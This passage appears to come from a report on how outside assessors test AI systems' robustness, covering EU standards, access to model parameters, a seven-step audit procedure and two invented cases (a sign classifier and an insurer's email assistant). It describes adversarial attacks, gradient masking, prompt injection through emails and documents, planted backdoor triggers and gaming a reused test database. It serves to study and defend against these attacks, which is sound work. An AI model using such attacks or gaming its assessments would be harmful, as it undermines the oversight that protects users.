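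ETSI gives its ratings in words, without figures, and some are hard to reconcile with the published experiments. It rates ZOO above Square Attack for query efficiency, although ZOO took up to 384,000 queries per image on a classifier that Square Attack fooled with about 200 on average. The two attacks have different goals, since ZOO looks for a small change to the image and Square Attack accepts any change within a set size. Even so, an assessor limited to 10,000 queries who trusted the ratings would choose the wrong attack.

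Sorting attacks into full and zero knowledge also groups together attacks that need different outputs from the model. ZOO and Square Attack need the model's scores, while the Boundary Attack needs only its top label. All three count as zero knowledge, so an assessor who receives only labels cannot run some of the zero-knowledge attacks on the list.

The catalogue covers only part of a security assessment. Its testing techniques are fuzzing (feeding a program many altered inputs), metamorphic and differential testing, and adversarial examples. It has no entries for training-data extraction, planted backdoors or prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. ETSI notes that testers also need to check how a model works with the rest of its system, but leaves that outside the report. As a technical report, it also does not oblige anyone to run a particular attack or to give an assessor the access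 that the attack needs.

ETSI warns testers to ensure that a system cannot recognise the test examples and behave differently for them. But it also considers it reasonable to build a database of adversarial examples for reuse, because they often transfer between models. A dishonest developer who obtained that database could train a model to handle exactly those examples, and the model would pass without being any more robust. An assessor can avoid this by generating new examples for each model, but the strongest attacks require access to the model's parameters.

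### A chain from circumstances to tests

*Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18282, starts from the system, whereas a catalogue starts from the attacks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft to help companies comply with Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act. That article requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance.

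The public can read the draft's introduction, scope, contents list and some of its definitions for free. The German standards body sells the full text from €149.80. The contents list shows the order in which a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to work:

| Clause | Subject | Example: a system that looks for wanted people in station camera footage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | circumstances | the cameras are in public view, and the model runs on a guarded server |
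| 7 | vulnerabilities | small changes to a face can change the match |
| 8 | threats | a wanted person wears glasses with a printed pattern |
| 9 | risks | how likely this is, and how much harm would follow |
| 10 | measures | train the model on such patterns, and have staff check doubtful matches |
| 11 | verification and testing | search for patterns that still defeat the system |
| 12 | documentation | record the reasoning and the results |

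(The example is invented; the clause subjects come from the draft.)

Clause 11 has separate headings for resistance to poisoned data (11.4), adversarial testing (11.5), confidentiality (11.6), exploitation of the model or algorithm (11.7) and red-teaming (11.8). Clause 11.2 covers the points in a system's life that trigger testing. Clause 11.5.4, "Attacker knowledge assumptions", deals with access. In the station example, the provider might assume that a wanted person can only walk past the cameras. The test becomes much harder if the provider instead assumes that the person has a stolen copy of the model and can run PGD on it at home.

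In DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, the clause on attacker knowledge and the one on acceptance criteria (11.9) each take up less than a page. The accompanying contents list shows clauses 11.5.4, 11.6 and 11.7 all starting on page 39, and clauses 11.8, 11.9 and 12 all starting on page 40. That leaves little room for pass marks for every kind of system, so providers will probably have to set and defend their own.

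The scope states that the document provides objective criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. But the introduction allows a provider to replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if the provider justifies the change in the technical documentation. Two companies with similar products could therefore assume different attackers, use different pass marks and both conform. An outsider comparing them would need to read the justifications as well as the results.

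Some of the draft's definitions also affect which tests a provider considers. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which fits images but leaves out most attacks on chatbots. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, with no limit on size. A note on confidentiality attacks, which include membership inference, mentions only attacks through outputs, responses or interfaces. A provider who took the note literally would run only query-based attacks and miss those that need the parameters, such as the attack by Suri and colleagues.

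The chain is easier to update than a list of techniques. If someone invents a better attack, the provider can add it under clause 11.5.2, on identifying relevant attacks, without waiting for a new edition of the standard. But each step depends on the one before. If nobody thinks of the printed glasses at clause 8, the tests at clause 11 will omit them, and the documentation will still look complete.

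The draft's contents list has no entry on the access an outside assessor should get. The draft is addressed to providers, who can normally read their own models' parameters. But a provider that buys a model from another company may only be able to query it, in which case it cannot run the white-box attack that its own assumptions require.

The Digital Omnibus on AI (text on EUR-Lex) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The new Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to set out in writing the technical access that the provider needs to comply. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by giving it a new purpose, the original provider must give that company "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", unless it had clearly specified that nobody should use its system that way. The amendment leaves the depth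 of that access to the parties. A supplier could argue that an interface is enough, and the provider would have to show that the required tests need more.

### Where the draft stands

CEN and CENELEC opened the draft for comment by their members on 7 May 2026, and DIN took comments from the German public until 15 July. The CEN and CENELEC catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one of the requested standards as published, on quality management, and the rest as in development.

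The final version may differ little from the May draft. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. If a draft passes its enquiry, they can publish it without the usual formal vote and defer comments to the next version. This saves months, but a weakness in the clause on attacker knowledge could remain until the standard is revised.

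Before a published standard has legal force, the European Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law and then submits a reference to it for the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. From then on, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness in how these standards are developed.

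Some providers will not need prEN 18282. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital elements, and fulfils the conditions in that law.

### Ladders of attacks, knowledge and confidence

A buyer or regulator may prefer a single grade to a long justification. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), an international group that publishes technical standards, sorts attacks on language models into four grades in its *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024). Roughly, a random attack (L1) varies the text without aiming at a weakness, a blind-box attack (L2) draws on general knowledge of how such models fail, a black-box attack (L3) also learns from the target's answers, and a white-box attack (L4) uses the target's internals.

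The grades are easy to understand and remind testers to try more than one kind of attack. But they rank attacks by how much the attacker knows, which is a poor guide to an attack's strength. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the most successful attackers were people who knew little about their targets. A model that withstands an old white-box attack at L4 may well fail against a strong black-box attack at L3, so testers should report results at every grade and name the attacks they used.

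Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, treats knowledge as one cost among several. Its evaluators add up points for what an attack requires: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity to reach it, and equipment. A higher total means a harder attack. Suppose an attack on a classifier takes a proficient attacker up to a week (3 points for the skill and 1 for the time), with unlimited access and ordinary computers (0 points each). The total is 4 before counting knowledge, which the scheme scores as follows:

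| Knowledge of the target that the attack needs | Points | Total | Difficulty of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: anyone can find it | 0 | 4 | basic |
| Restricted: the developer shares it under confidentiality agreements | 3 | 7 | basic |
| Sensitive: only particular teams at the developer have it | 7 | 11 | enhanced-basic |
| Critical: a few people have it, under tight control | 11 | 15 | moderate |

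If the attack needs the model's parameters and only a few employees can reach them, the total is 15. A product that has to withstand only enhanced-basic attackers could pass despite this fault. If someone then publishes the parameters, the total drops to 4, and the product would fail at every grade because of the same fault, even though the model hasn't changed.

This scoring is in tension with Kerckhoffs' principle because it lets secrecy make up for a weak design. However, an evaluator can see exactly how much of a grade depends on secrecy by setting the knowledge score to zero. The other scores can also go out of date. AI agents that design new gradient attacks, like those in *Claudini*, could reduce the time and expertise an attack needs, and an evaluator would then have to rescore the same attack.

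Common Criteria also separates the evaluator's access from the attacker's knowledge. From the fourth of its seven assurance levels up, the evaluator examines source code for at least part of the product, but still adds points to an attack's difficulty rating if it requires knowledge that a real attacker would find hard to get. Someone assessing an AI model could likewise use its parameters to search for faults, then estimate how much an attacker would need to know about the parameters to exploit each one.

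Two proposals from January 2026 define graded levels for assessing the most advanced AI models. Charnock and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access*, grade what an outside evaluator can do with the model. Their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade how much confidence an audit deserves. Their four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

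An evaluator can easily have extensive access to a model and still be unable to draw confident conclusions about it. Someone who gets a large model's parameters for two days, with no documents and too few processors to run it properly, has white-box access but can conclude very little. An evaluator with six months of queries, training data and staff interviews may learn much more. Brundage and colleagues' ladder is therefore closer to what a reader of an audit wants to know. But a developer would find it easier to sign a contract based on Charnock and colleagues' ladder, because it lists things the developer can hand over.

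"Level 3" means something different on each of these scales. For WDTA it is a black-box attack, for Charnock and colleagues it is white-box access for the evaluator, and for Brundage and colleagues it is a high degree of confidence in the audit. If a report gives a level without naming the scale, readers can't tell what the level means.

### Parameters as a last resort

None of the documents so far gives an outsider a legal right to see the parameters. The EU's AI Act does, for some systems. Its Annex VII sets out how a notified body examines a high-risk system. A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority has designated to check products before they go on sale. It proceeds in steps:

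1. Under point 4.3, the body studies the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
2. Under point 4.4, it may demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body runs its own.
3. Under point 4.5, it may see the trained model and the relevant parameters. This access must be necessary to assess conformity, all other reasonable means must have proved insufficient, and the body must give reasons for its request.

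The third step protects trade secrets and limits the number of people who could leak a model. It also saves money where cheaper tests are enough, as they often are. In AuditBench, for example, the best tools for finding hidden behaviours all worked by querying the model.

The objection is that some faults, such as backdoors and those hidden by gradient masking, may not show up until someone inspects the model's internals. If a notified body has to point to something suspicious before it may ask for the parameters, it will never ask in these cases, even though they are the ones where it most needs access.

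The wording of point 4.5 allows a better reading, in which the other means must have proved insufficient to verify that the system conforms but need not have found signs of a fault. A notified body could argue that failed attacks and clean queries can never prove robustness within a given ε, but that a verifier with access to the parameters could do so for a small classifier. This argument would work best where the provider's own claims call for a proof. No verifier can handle a large language model, so there the body would have to show that some other white-box test would help.

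Under point 4.4, a notified body can avoid much of the problem by asking the provider to run PGD, Auto-PGD or a fine-tuning test and hand over the results. The body does not need to see the model's parameters, but it has to trust that the provider ran the attack properly on the right model. Since developers often overestimate their own defences, the body should specify the attack, its settings and the warning signs of gradient masking to check for.

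### Which systems the rule covers

Most high-risk systems will never be assessed by a notified body. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and the Act can require a notified body only for the first, biometrics. Even there, a provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may assess itself instead. High-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts follows the procedure in the law for that product. The table combines these rules with the dates in the Digital Omnibus.

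| System | Who assesses it before sale | Outside access to parameters under point 4.5 | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, standards missing or not fully applied | notified body | yes, as a last resort | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards fully applied | the provider, if it chooses | none | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses | the provider | none | 2 December 2027 |
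| AI in toys, lifts and similar products | the body or manufacturer that the product's own law names | yes, if a notified body takes part | 2 August 2028 |

Because the cybersecurity standard is delayed, biometric providers generally still have to go to a notified body, which can ask for the parameters. Once the Official Journal carries references to standards covering all the requirements, providers that apply them may avoid both the notified body and its request for parameters. The standard, though meant to improve testing, would then reduce the number of outsiders with a right to test.

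Providers assess their own systems for hiring, credit scoring and some other uses, and outside scrutiny of these systems comes mainly from national market surveillance authorities after sale. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, such an authority can obtain source code as a last resort. Source code, the program that trains or runs the model, need not include the parameters. An authority that received only the code could therefore read the architecture but could not compute a gradient.

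The Omnibus also took machinery out of the group of products to which the Act applies directly. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The recital explaining this change lists the provisions to carry over. The list includes those on robustness and cybersecurity, but omits Annex VII and Article 43, which brings in that annex. An assessor of an AI-controlled machine may therefore have no comparable right to see the AI model's parameters.

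Older systems get a further exemption. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that starts selling in November 2027 could therefore sell an unchanged product for years without review by a notified body.

A right to see a model's parameters is useful only to a body that can test with them. The Omnibus introduces codes for products, biometric uses and the underlying AI technology, so that authorities can designate each body for the systems it understands. Bodies that already check products under other laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements apply to those products. A body that has long checked lifts, for example, will have to show in its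 application that it can also assess a neural network.

### Access to general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Notified bodies do not examine these models. Under Article 92, in its 2024 wording, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has requested from the provider is not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

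For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention parameters, but its wording may be broad enough for white-box testing, because an interface that runs backward passes and fine-tuning on request would allow nearly every white-box test. A provider could still dispute whether a particular means is appropriate. When the Commission investigates systemic risks, it does not have to try every other reasonable means first, as a notified body must under Annex VII. It can also fine a provider that refuses access, a power it has had since 2 August 2026.

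Developers sign the general-purpose AI code of practice voluntarily. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to give the teams that evaluate their models adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, logits, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found no suitable evaluator.

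This list matches the evidence on testing better than Annex VII does, because most white-box attacks and probes need gradients or activations rather than the parameters themselves. The commitment also applies from the start of an evaluation, so nobody first has to show that queries have failed.

The commitment's weak point is the phrase "where appropriate", because the developer is the first to judge what an evaluation needs. A developer could give its own team access to gradients, limit an outside team to queries, and defend both choices as adequate. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose could make the commitment easier to check if the code or a contract specified a level for each kind of risk.

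The code also carries less legal weight than a standard. As European Parliament Research points out, only providers that follow harmonised standards are presumed to have complied, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

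## How does an assessor get from a requirement to a list of tests?

The draft standard prEN 18282 sets an order of work and ETSI's catalogue lists attacks, but an assessor still has to turn a requirement such as "the system shall resist manipulated inputs" into tests and a verdict on one product. A decision tree, which is a fixed series of yes-or-no questions about one requirement, can help. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. If two assessors reach different verdicts, they can look for the question they answered differently.

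### A tree for one requirement

A detailed public model comes from ordinary electronics. CEN/CENELEC's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), the first part of a series called EN 18031, covers internet-connected devices such as home routers and does not deal with AI. Under its first requirement, ACM-1, a device must control who can reach its security and network settings and functions, which the standard calls assets. The tree has four questions, and the manufacturer answers them separately for each asset:

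| Question | If yes | If no | Evidence for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the asset meant to be open to the public? | not applicable | question 2 | a description of the intended function |
| 2. Does the place of use already keep unauthorised people out? | not applicable | question 3 | a description of the local controls and how they identify people |
| 3. Does the law rule out access control? | not applicable | question 4 | the legal passages and why they apply |
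| 4. Does the device control access to the asset? | pass | fail | a description of the mechanism |

A Bluetooth signal that announces a device to everyone nearby leaves the tree at question 1, while a router's settings page usually goes on to question 4. The device passes if at least one asset passes, none fails and every answer has a correct justification, so even a secure device fails if a justification is missing.

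The assessor checks the answers by reading the evidence, searching the device for assets the manufacturer left out, and trying the mechanisms on the working device. An asset missing from the documents is also a fail.

The early exits are the easiest part of the tree to misuse. Storhaug (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity Under EN 18031* that an asset that leaves ACM-1 as "not applicable" is also exempt from the later requirements on access control and checking users' identities. A manufacturer might argue that a home is a secure place, but guests often get the Wi-Fi password, which lets them reach any poorly protected device on the network. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by answering "not applicable" to adversarial examples because the model runs on a guarded server, even though strangers supply its input images.

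The rules for combining answers also need care. For cryptography, a device passes only if no path through the tree ends in a fail, but it fails on this ground only if every path does. Taken literally, these rules give a device with one well-encrypted asset and one badly encrypted asset the remaining verdict, "not applicable". This is probably a drafting error, since one failed path is enough for a device to fail under ACM-1.

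An assessor can follow the path correctly and still reach a pass that the law does not accept. For example, the standard's clauses on default passwords let a manufacturer give users the option of no password. But according to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, a device that offers this option loses the legal presumption that it conforms.

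GEC-6, on checking inputs, is the requirement closest to an adversarial test. The assessor sends malformed messages and tries known attacks, and the device passes if there is "no evidence" that any of them succeeded. A weak tester is therefore more likely to pass a device than a strong one. CEN/CENELEC admit that security has no equivalent of a thermometer. They also admit that two evaluators may judge the same device differently and that an updated tool may find new faults. They say their approach improves assessments but cannot solve this problem.

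### A tree that ends in threats

EN 18031 starts from a known requirement, while OWASP's decision tree is useful earlier, when the assessor does not yet know which threats matter. In the August 2025 edition of the OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide to AI security, readers answer a series of questions to find the attacks that apply to their system. Snyk's *OWASP AI Exchange*, a security company's introduction to the guide, gives examples of these questions: whether the system is generative, whether it retrieves documents, who hosts the model, whether the inputs are sensitive and whether the outputs trigger actions.

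The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* extends the tree for systems that look up documents and add them to the model's prompt. These are four of its questions:

| Question | Answer that raises a threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system insert retrieved text into the model's input? | yes | instructions hidden in a document |
| Can anyone other than trusted engineers influence the documents? | yes | poisoned documents |
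| Can users retrieve only what they may read at the source? | no | leaks from one user to another |
| If an access check fails, does the system answer anyway? | yes | attackers who cause failures on purpose |

The answers to OWASP's questions produce a list of threats, not a pass or a fail, and several threats can apply at once. An assessor can use the questions to choose the threats, then build a tree for each one, like the tree for ACM-1. But the questions are about the product, so two assessors with very different access would get the same list of threats and might not be able to run the same tests.

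### Seven steps from requirement to verdict

The procedure below combines the two kinds of tree and adds questions about access. No single source contains the whole procedure.

1. Does the requirement apply, and can the assessor write it as a testable property? If it does not apply, the verdict is "not applicable", with evidence. Otherwise the property names the model version, the inputs, the required behaviour and the pass mark. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe an audit method from the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA that requires a statistical definition of the setting in which the system will work, a minimum performance based on risk, and a test on independent samples from that setting. If nobody can write such a property, the requirement goes back to its author.
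2. What does the attacker know, and how much may they change or try? The assessor sets the attacker's knowledge, the perturbation budget and the query budget. The draft prEN 18282 has a clause on attacker knowledge, and Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.
3. What can the assessor reach? For each component, the assessor asks whether they know the architecture, whether they can read the parameters, and whether they or the developer can compute gradients. These questions follow from the access levels of Casper and colleagues.
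4. Which tests does the property need, and which of them can the assessor run? The assessor lists the known kinds of attack open to the attacker in step 2, with the help of a catalogue such as ETSI's, and marks those that step 3 rules out. OWASP advises testers to set minimum coverage in advance and to report every untested category of threat as a finding.
5. Do the tests work? OWASP recommends confirming first that the defences work under normal conditions, because otherwise a tester cannot distinguish a defence that fails under attack from one that never worked. The assessor then looks for Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking, and repairs and reruns any attack that shows one.
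6. What is the verdict? If the tests disprove the property, the model fails. If all the tests on the list come back clean, or a verifier proves the property, it passes. If the results are clean but some tests are missing, the verdict is "inconclusive". The first two verdicts come from EN 18031, and the third resembles a verifier's "unknown".
7. What access did the assessor have? Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, call for a policy that states what an auditor can and cannot inspect, for how long, and how the restrictions limit the conclusions. The assessor reports all of this alongside the verdict.

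Step 2 comes before step 3 because an assessor who began with their own access could easily assume that the attacker knows no more than they do, and every test would then appear complete.

### What architecture and parameters each allow

Steps 3 and 4 depend heavily on two facts, which give four combinations. The table assumes that the assessor can also send queries.

| | Parameters known | Parameters unknown |
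|---|---|---|
| **Architecture known** | every query test; PGD, Auto-PGD and Carlini–Wagner; verification of small networks; probes, steering and fine-tuning | every query test; a surrogate with the same architecture; query attacks chosen to suit the architecture |
| **Architecture unknown** | every query test; comparison of the parameter file with published models; the white-box tests once the assessor has rebuilt the architecture | random corruptions; metamorphic and differential tests; Square Attack and the Boundary Attack; prompts and red-teaming; a surrogate with a guessed architecture |

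Knowing only the architecture helps mainly with choosing a surrogate, the model an assessor trains to stand in for the target. If the target is a transformer, the assessor can train a transformer, because attacks transfer poorly between transformers and convolutional networks. If the target is convolutional, Square Attack's patches suit its sliding filters. The architecture may also reveal a rounding step that would spoil estimated gradients. For the small scorer, knowing the architecture was enough to recover the parameters with three queries.

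The opposite case, parameters without an architecture, can arise when someone supplies a file of numbers but not the program that uses them. Suppose the file contains 2, −1 and 1. These could be the weights of the small scorer, 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, or the weights and constant of a scorer with two inputs, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1. One query with every input set to zero would distinguish them, because the first scorer gives 0 and the second gives 1.

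For a real network, the sizes of the tables of numbers in the file reveal much of the layout, but not necessarily the functions between layers or what happens to an image before the first layer. The assessor has to rebuild the program and check that its outputs match the running model's on many inputs.

Step 3 needs a separate question about gradients because an assessor can get gradients through an interface without having the parameters, or can have the parameters and get only zero gradients.

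### Why a pass needs more than a fail

A single failure disproves a property that allows none, so an assessor who can only query the model can fail it as conclusively as one who has its parameters. If the attacks find no failure, that result covers only the inputs they tried.

The same asymmetry applies when the property has a pass mark, such as a robust accuracy of at least 70%. One fooled image is no longer enough to show that the model fails. But if an attack leaves 66% accuracy on a large enough sample, the model has failed, because a stronger attack could only lower that figure. A result of 75% doesn't show that the model passes, since a stronger attack might still bring it below 70%.

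A failure counts only if it falls within the property, meaning that the change fits the budget and the model is the version under assessment. A failure that appears after someone edits the activations does not disprove a property about prompts. Under OWASP's procedure for prompt injection, a system fails only if a successful attack causes harm that is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. Before testing, testers set aside attacks whose risk they would accept. This is sensible as long as the assessor decides in step 1 which harms are acceptable, since it would be easy to call a harm acceptable after finding it.

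The model passes if the assessor could run every known kind of attack that the property covers and no attack succeeds. If no attack succeeds but the assessor could not run some of those kinds, the result is inconclusive, unless the assessor has a proof.

Without this extra verdict, an assessor who finds no fault but could run only some of the tests must choose between a pass and a fail, and both are misleading. A pass would reward developers for giving little access, because fewer tests mean fewer chances to fail. A fail would suggest a fault that nobody has found, and a buyer could not tell whether to ask the developer for a repair or for more access. EN 18031 makes a missing justification a fail, which is reasonable for a document that the manufacturer could have written, but less reasonable when another company holds the model or the assessor ran out of computing time.

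The main objection to an "inconclusive" verdict is that a developer who expects to fail could withhold access to get one. A law or contract can prevent this by giving "fail" and "inconclusive" the same consequence, such as a ban on sale, while the assessor's report keeps them separate. Assessors might also use "inconclusive" to avoid committing to a pass or fail, so they should have to name each missing test and the access it needs.

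### A road-sign classifier with full access

In the first case, a carmaker wants to know whether its sign reader withstands small changes to the camera's image. The assessor is an outside laboratory that has access to the complete model. The facts and numbers in both cases are invented.

| Step | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Property | robust accuracy of at least 70% on daytime photographs of signs | 1,000 photographs from roads that supplied no training pictures |
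| 2. Attacker | has a copy of the model and can change each colour value by up to 4/255 | threat analysis: an owner can copy the file from the car |
| 3. Access | architecture, parameters and gradients | code and model file, matched to the version in the car |
| 4. Tests | PGD, Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, and Square Attack | list of attacks and settings |
| 5. Check of the tests | Square Attack beats PGD, so the gradients are suspect | attack logs before and after the repair |
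| 6. Verdict | fail, with 66% robust accuracy | the changed images that fool the classifier |
| 7. Record of access | full access for three weeks, nothing withheld | access agreement |

Step 5 changes the outcome. The classifier reads 98% of unchanged photographs correctly. PGD and Auto-PGD leave its accuracy at 97%, and Square Attack leaves it at 78%, so the model appears to clear the 70% mark. But Square Attack uses only queries, and when a query attack beats gradient attacks, the gradients may be unreliable. The assessor reads the code and finds that it rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels before the first layer, which makes the gradients zero.

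The assessor runs the backward pass as if there were no rounding and repeats the gradient attacks. An image now counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, and 66% of the images pass. With 1,000 images, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 68.5%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the failure to meet the requirement.

The carmaker then retrains the classifier on adversarial examples and removes the rounding. The assessor fills in a new form and repeats every test. Robust accuracy is now 75%, with a lower 95% limit of about 72.7%, and the query attack no longer beats the gradient attacks, so the new version passes.

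This pass is based on attacks having failed, since even the winner of VNN-COMP 2026 proved nothing about the competition's traffic-sign classifiers. It also does not cover stickers on signs, which change a few pixels by a large amount, so the carmaker needs a separate form for them.

### A hosted language model reached by queries

In the second case, an insurer has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up records and writes replies. It runs on another company's hosted model, which the insurer can only query. The insurer requires that nobody can misuse the assistant to obtain customer data. The assessor derives two properties from this requirement, one about emails and one about a trigger phrase that someone may have planted during training.

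| Step | Emails from outsiders | A planted trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Property | no email makes the assistant reveal another customer's record; the test must rule out a success rate of 1% | no planted phrase makes the assistant reveal records | list of record types and email scenarios |
| 2. Attacker | can send ten emails per scenario and knows the insurer's filters and instructions | influenced the training data and knows the phrase | threat analysis |
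| 3. Access | queries to the model; full access to the insurer's filters and record search | the same | contract with the model's provider |
| 4. Tests | known attacks adapted to insurance, attacks that a second model revises, and human red-teaming | unusual prompts only; no search of training data, probes or retraining | test list with missing tests marked |
| 5. Check of the tests | ordinary emails get correct replies, and the detector catches a leak staged on purpose | no known trigger to check against | logs |
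| 6. Verdict | pass: no leak in 400 scenarios | inconclusive | logs and the list of missing tests |
| 7. Record of access | model version and dates; the provider withheld parameters, activations and training data | the same | correspondence with the provider |

Queries are enough to test the first property, because the attacker can only send emails and the assessor can do the same. The test emails go through the insurer's real mail system, so the filters and record search handle them as usual. The assessor draws the 400 scenarios at random from the kinds of email the insurer receives and makes ten attempts at each. With no leak, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the share of similar scenarios in which these attacks would succeed. One leaked record would have meant a fail, even though the assessor saw nothing inside the model.

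Some faults do not involve the model. To check for one, the assessor can log in to the record search as one customer and ask for another's file. OWASP counts the test as failed if the search returns the file, even if the model then declines to use it, because the data have already crossed the boundary meant to protect them. The insurer's record search passes this test too.

The second property is different because the attacker knows a secret phrase that the assessor has almost no chance of guessing. The tests that might find traces of it need training data, activations or retraining, and the provider offers none of these. More access might not settle the question either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors can be undetectable. The insurer could return to step 1 and replace the property with one about the provider's conduct, such as keeping records of who can add training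 data. The new property would be easier to check but would prove less about the model.

The insurer also needs one verdict for the whole requirement. If the rule in EN 18031 is extended to four verdicts, any fail makes the requirement a fail. If nothing fails, any inconclusive result makes it inconclusive. The assistant's overall verdict is therefore inconclusive. The insurer can still lower the risk by having staff approve every reply that contains a customer record.

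A different choice of attacker in step 2 could also have changed the first verdict. If the insurer had assumed that someone might steal the provider's parameters, the list in step 4 would have included gradient attacks on the model itself, and 400 clean scenarios would not have been enough for a pass.

### Checking the procedure for gaps

Owotogbe and colleagues offer a way to check whether the seven steps leave anything out. They reviewed 74 studies and derived 43 "meta-requirements" that any method of auditing robustness should meet. They asked 128 practitioners to rate these requirements, and 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". They added a 44th, on components from outside suppliers, after comments from two respondents.

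The seven steps cover the central items on the list, such as defining the scope, testing the model under stated conditions and reporting limits on access. They miss at least six others:

| Missing item | How it matters in the two cases | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs with other properties | after retraining, the sign classifier misreads 7% of unchanged photographs instead of 2% | accuracy before and after each repair (step 6) |
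| Quality of the test data | if 3% of the photographs have wrong labels, a perfect classifier scores only 97% | a check of the labels (step 5) |
| Outside components | the provider may change the hosted model or its filters | each component and who controls it (step 3) |
| Reassessment | the insurer's pass applies to one model version | the changes that require a new test (step 7) |
| Responsibility for decisions | someone must decide whether to use an assistant with an inconclusive verdict | the name of that person (step 6) |
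| Independence of the assessor | the carmaker may have chosen and paid the laboratory | who chose and paid the assessor, and any earlier work on the system (step 7) |

The trade-off is the most serious gap. Drivers pass ordinary signs far more often than altered ones, so the retrained classifier could cause more accidents than the one that failed. The carmaker would not learn this from the original form, which covers only robust accuracy. Adding a second property, a minimum accuracy on unchanged photographs, would make the verdict account for the loss.

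The comparison also supports the fourth verdict. Several of the 44 requirements oblige the auditor to explain how limited access restricts the conclusion, but none specifies a verdict for an audit with too little access. An auditor could therefore meet all 44 by reporting a pass at the start of the report and explaining the restrictions much later.

Meeting the 44 requirements would not show that an audit method finds faults. Most practitioners will agree that an audit should define its scope or check its data. Only 143 of the 1,720 people whom Owotogbe and colleagues invited replied, and the researchers have not yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits. The seven steps are also untested as a whole. A fair trial would give several assessors the same model with a known fault but different levels of access, and count how often they wrote "pass" when they should have written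 "inconclusive".

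## How can outside assessors get access without the parameters leaking?

In the insurer's case, one verdict was inconclusive because the language model's provider withheld the parameters, activations and training data. Developers have a serious reason to refuse such access, because they can't recall a stolen model, and whoever holds the file can retrain it to drop its safeguards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Every remote connection adds to the risk of theft. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaked access keys can stay valid for months, and that an intruder could use one to copy the parameters or plant a backdoor.

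Trade secrets, such as a training method, are harder to guard because an assessor can remember them. Charnock and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access* that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass on such knowledge. One such evaluator, the non-profit METR, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Several arrangements reduce these risks, and each allows different tests:

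| Arrangement | Tests it allows | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface returning probabilities | Square Attack, estimated gradients, membership inference from the loss | little more than ordinary queries | the model's size and some of its architecture |
| Interface returning activations or gradients | probes, PGD, Auto-PGD, token searches | special software and staff to run it | some parameters, if the interface has no limits |
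| Remote retraining | tampering tests, checks for sandbagging | computing time for each retrained copy | use of a copy without safeguards |
| Secure enclave | any test that both sides approve in advance | slow and awkward for large models | whatever a flaw in the chip exposes |
| Sealed room | any white-box test its computers can run | secure equipment, supervisors and travel | what the assessors remember |
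| Evaluators inside the company | tests of live systems, interviews, and any model tests the contract allows | weeks or months of staff time on both sides | secrets that the assessors see or overhear |

### Bringing the test to the model

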